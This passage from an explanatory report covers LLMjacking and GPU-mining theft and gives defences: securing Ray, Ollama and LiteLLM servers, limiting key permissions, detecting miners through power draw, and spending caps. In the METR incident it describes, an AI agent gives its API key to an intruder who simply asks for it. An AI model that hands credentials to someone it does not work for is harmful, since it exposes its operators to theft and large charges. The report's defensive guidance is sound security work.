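Some AI programs accept commands from anyone who can reach them. Ray runs any job it receives, and IT Brew's *What is LLMjacking, and why should IT pros care?* describes intruders who ran an automated attack tool using an Ollama server that was on the open internet and required no password. Operators can block such access by keeping these programs on a private network and requiring a login. For Ray, Hive Pro's *ShadowRay Strikes Back* recommends putting the dashboard and job interface behind a firewall and letting only a small group submit jobs. Ray's developer, Anyscale,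 offers a tool that checks for exposed ports, according to OffSeq's *ShadowRay 2.0 Exploits Unpatched Ray Flaw to Build Self-Spreading GPU Cryptomining Botnet*.

A login can also fail without anyone noticing. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, reports losing an API key this way in March 2026. One of its researchers ran AI agents on a rented Amazon server behind a Google login. An error in the AI-written app switched the login off, which left the server open to the internet for several days. An intruder found the server, asked an agent for its API key and got it. Trying to reach the server from outside without logging in would have revealed the problem.

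LiteLLM gateways also need to be updated promptly. One flaw probably let PoeLLM's operator run commands on unpatched servers. Another let an intruder turn ordinary access keys into administrator credentials, as Help Net Security reports. Microsoft (2026) warns that AI gateways concentrate credentials, data access and the ability to run programs, so breaking into one can expose many other systems. The security company Wiz ran decoy servers for 90 days and recorded sustained attacks on LiteLLM and other AI services, according to eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026).

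### Keys and permissions

Scanning public code catches only some leaked keys. Thieves also take keys from developers' own computers, where coding assistants may store them unencrypted in configuration files, according to SecurityBrief US.

A key can also become sensitive after its owner has published it. Techzine's *Misused Gemini API key results in sky-high AI costs for startup* reports that the security company Truffle Security found 2,863 active Google keys on the public internet that also worked with Gemini. Many were created as identifiers for services such as Google Maps, and some were visible in websites' code. Once a developer added Gemini to the key's project, anyone who copied the key could use Gemini at the developer's expense. Google says it now detects leaked keys and blocks them from Gemini. Developers can also restrict each key to the service it was made for.

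Operators have to cancel stolen keys quickly. Smith's *AI Token Jacking* cites a Unit 42 finding that criminals feed stolen keys into resale services within minutes, so a daily scan could come too late. Cancelling a key protects its owner but may not hurt the reseller much. LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times article, reports that some sellers promise a free replacement if a provider blocks the account they sold.

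Short-lived credentials limit the damage even if nobody notices the theft. Dan Moore of FusionAuth, which makes login software, recommends them in IT Brew, and also recommends giving each person access only to the specific model they need. But an expiry time doesn't limit how fast a thief can run up charges. In the Jet Night case, charges averaged about $125,000 an hour, so even a one-hour credential could have been expensive.

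An intruder may also be able to issue new credentials. In the CrowdStrike case from May 2026, the intruder began with a long-term key that gave no access to the AI models. Business Standard (2026) reports that the intruder then obtained temporary credentials, gained broader permissions and completed the access requirements in the administration console. Accounts that only send requests to a model should therefore not be allowed to create credentials, change permissions or switch on services.

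Mandiant advises companies to watch for changes to their AI accounts and services. In cases where intruders had to switch on AI services before using them, an alert at that point would have come before the first charge. After a theft, the company has to find and delete any accounts the intruder created, because cancelling the stolen key doesn't disable them.

### Restricting what a hijacked machine can do

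An operator can configure a cluster to run only programs on an allowlist. In the Ray attacks, the malware arrived as an ordinary job, which an allowlist would have rejected. Allowlists suit servers that run the same few programs every day, but they are harder to use on research clusters, where people constantly run new code. An intruder with full control of a machine can also bypass the scheduler that enforces the list.

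Restricting network traffic can stop a miner that is already running, because the miner must exchange data with a pool to earn anything. Blocking known pools is easy, but attackers can evade the block. Tesla's intruders hid their pool's address, and the malware Akamai studied used a peer-to-peer network. A stricter rule blocks all outgoing connections except those the server needs. Under that rule, a server that needs GitHub could still read PoeLLM's poem but could not reach the controlling server or the mining pool.

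This rule can also hide an exposed Ray cluster from attackers, who test targets by making them contact an outside address. Wiz notes that this contact can be a DNS lookup (a request to the internet's directory of names), so the operator has to restrict DNS lookups too. The rule is impractical for agents that browse the web, because nobody can list in advance all the sites they need to reach.

Monitoring traffic can also reveal mining. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the security company Darktrace detected signs of mining on a customer's Amazon server on 12 June 2026. The server ran LiteLLM and had permission to use Amazon's hosted AI models, so the intruder might have been able to use those as well. Darktrace alerted the customer, and the server went offline. This single success doesn't show how often traffic monitoring misses miners or raises false alarms.

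Processor load is a less reliable sign of mining. Hive Pro suggests alerts for unusual use approaching 100 per cent, while OffSeq advises looking for abnormal use of around 60 per cent. An alert set near 100 per cent would miss a miner capped at 60 per cent, and it would often go off on a server doing legitimate AI work.

Deleting the miner may not end the infection. The ComfyUI malware that Censys studied had three ways to restart itself even after someone deleted the miner and rebooted the machine. A later version added a component, disguised as a GPU performance monitor, that downloaded the malware again every six hours. It is safer to rebuild the machine from a clean copy and replace every key stored on it.

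### Measuring power outside the server's software

An intruder who falsifies a server's GPU readings can't change the readings of a separate power meter in the rack, because the meter doesn't depend on the server's software. Many servers also have a management controller, a small separate computer that can read the power supplies' sensors. This second check is only partly independent, because an intruder may be able to reach a poorly secured controller from the server itself. Cloud customers usually can't access the meter or the controller, so these checks are mainly for the hardware's owner.

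A simple test compares the measured power with the power that the scheduled work should need:

excess = P_measured − (P_idle + Σ P_job)

The operator takes the server's measured power draw and subtracts its draw with no jobs running and the power each scheduled job normally adds. If the average excess over, say, 15 minutes is above a threshold, the operator investigates.

Suppose an eight-GPU server draws 2 kilowatts when idle, including 100 watts for each GPU. If all eight GPUs start mining at 700 watts, the server's draw rises by 4.8 kilowatts, far above an alert threshold of 1 kilowatt. A miner that uses only one GPU adds 0.6 kilowatts and goes unnoticed.

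The test also fails on a busy server, where mining adds little to total power, so energy per completed job is a better measure there. If a miner takes a quarter of the computing time and power stays the same, energy per legitimate job rises by a third. An energy-latency attack can also raise this figure, so the operator still has to find the cause.

False alarms can come from faster fans on a hot day, a job someone started outside the scheduler, or a job that processes larger batches than usual. Testing 1,000 servers every 15 minutes means 96,000 tests a day, so a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand would produce 96 false alarms daily. Requiring the excess to last longer before raising an alarm would reduce that number but give a miner more time. The test works best on machines with no scheduled work, because their normal power draw is easiest to predict.

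### Spending alerts and hard limits

Power readings can't reveal the use of a stolen API key, so the victim has to watch the account's usage and charges. A spending alert only sends a message, while a hard limit blocks further use. After spending passes the alert level, the further loss is

loss = rate of spending × (reporting delay + response time)

The table applies this to a theft of $100,000 a day and to the faster Jet Night case.

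| Total delay | Loss at $100,000 a day | Loss at the Jet Night rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | $350 | $10,000 |
| 6 hours | $25,000 | $750,000 |
| 8 hours | $33,000 | $1 million |

Billing delays of several hours are realistic. Google acknowledges in *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls* (Nambi, 2026) that ordinary billing data can take hours to reconcile. *AWS Budgets Has an 8-Hour Delay. Your Bedrock Bill Doesn't* (LLMCap, 2026) gives a delay of eight hours for Amazon's budget tool, though this figure comes from a vendor's blog, not Amazon.

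Google announced a hard spending limit in July 2026, as a public preview. The customer sets a monthly amount for one service in one project, and Google blocks further use within minutes of the project reaching that amount. Customers still pay for any capacity they have committed to buy. The preview covers the Gemini API, Google's agent platform and two services that run customers' programs. It does not cover ordinary virtual machines, so a thief who starts large GPU machines could still run up a bill.

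A thief must also be unable to change the limit. An authorised user can lift Google's cap with one click, and the intruder described by ITmedia used the victim's own permissions to request more GPUs. The right to raise limits should therefore belong to a separate account that nobody uses for everyday work.

Companies can also set spending limits at their own gateway. Cloudflare's version, in open beta, calculates the cost of each request and by default blocks further requests once spending reaches the limit. A gateway limit doesn't protect against a thief who has a key issued by the model provider, because the thief can contact the provider directly. Companies should therefore give employees and programs keys that work only at the gateway.

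Hard limits can interrupt legitimate work. FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, calls a company-wide cap a "bullet-proof stop-loss" but warns that setting it wrongly can cause a complete outage. It lists quotas for each key or team as a finer control. Some accounts have no hard limit available. METR's stolen key drew on free credits from a model developer, and METR could not set a spending limit on it at the time.

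### Why growing AI use makes theft harder to see

The thief used METR's key for three weeks and consumed credits worth about $600,000. METR says its staff were used to very large token counts and frequent rate-limit errors, many of them spurious, so the theft looked like ordinary testing. METR has since added spending alerts where possible and removed alerts that were mostly noise.

Heavy legitimate use can hide a theft. Suppose a company's daily AI spending has a standard deviation of 10 per cent of its average, and the company investigates any day that exceeds the average by three standard deviations. If it spends an average of $1,000 a day, it would investigate an extra $300. At $100,000 a day, it would overlook any extra spending below $30,000, including the about $29,000 worth of credits that METR's thief used each day.

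Tracking each key's spending separately helps detect smaller increases. If the larger company divides its spending equally among 100 keys, and each varies by the same percentage, an extra $300 on one key would trigger an investigation. If spending is normally distributed, the 100 keys together would cause about one false alarm a week.

The average is also hard to establish while legitimate use is growing. LB.ua reports that John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat-intelligence group, told the Financial Times that this is the best time for hackers to slip in unnoticed, because companies are only starting to work out how much AI they will use. Thieves who use little can go unnoticed at any company. Crystal Morin of Sysdig told IT Brew that 2 billion tokens a day might show up as a spike, but that a thief who automates less could stay "under the radar".

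### Who is liable for the charges

In February 2026, someone ran up $82,314 in charges within 48 hours on a Google API key belonging to three developers in Mexico. The developers normally spent about $180 a month and feared bankruptcy, according to Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges*. A Google representative told them that customers are responsible for securing their own credentials. Maruccia, in *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000*, reports that Google had not offered to reduce the bill at that point.

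Responsibility is less clear if the key was one of the keys that customers could once publish safely. The developers denied knowingly exposing it, and it is not known how the thief obtained it. The account comes mainly from one developer's posts on Reddit, and the final settlement may have been different.

METR did not face a comparable bill because its credits were free, so the model developer bore the computing cost. For paying customers, a hard spending limit is safer than relying on a refund. The thief in the Mexican case spent about $29 a minute on average. A $500 cap with a five-minute delay would have limited the bill to about $640, but Google did not announce its spend caps until more than five months later.
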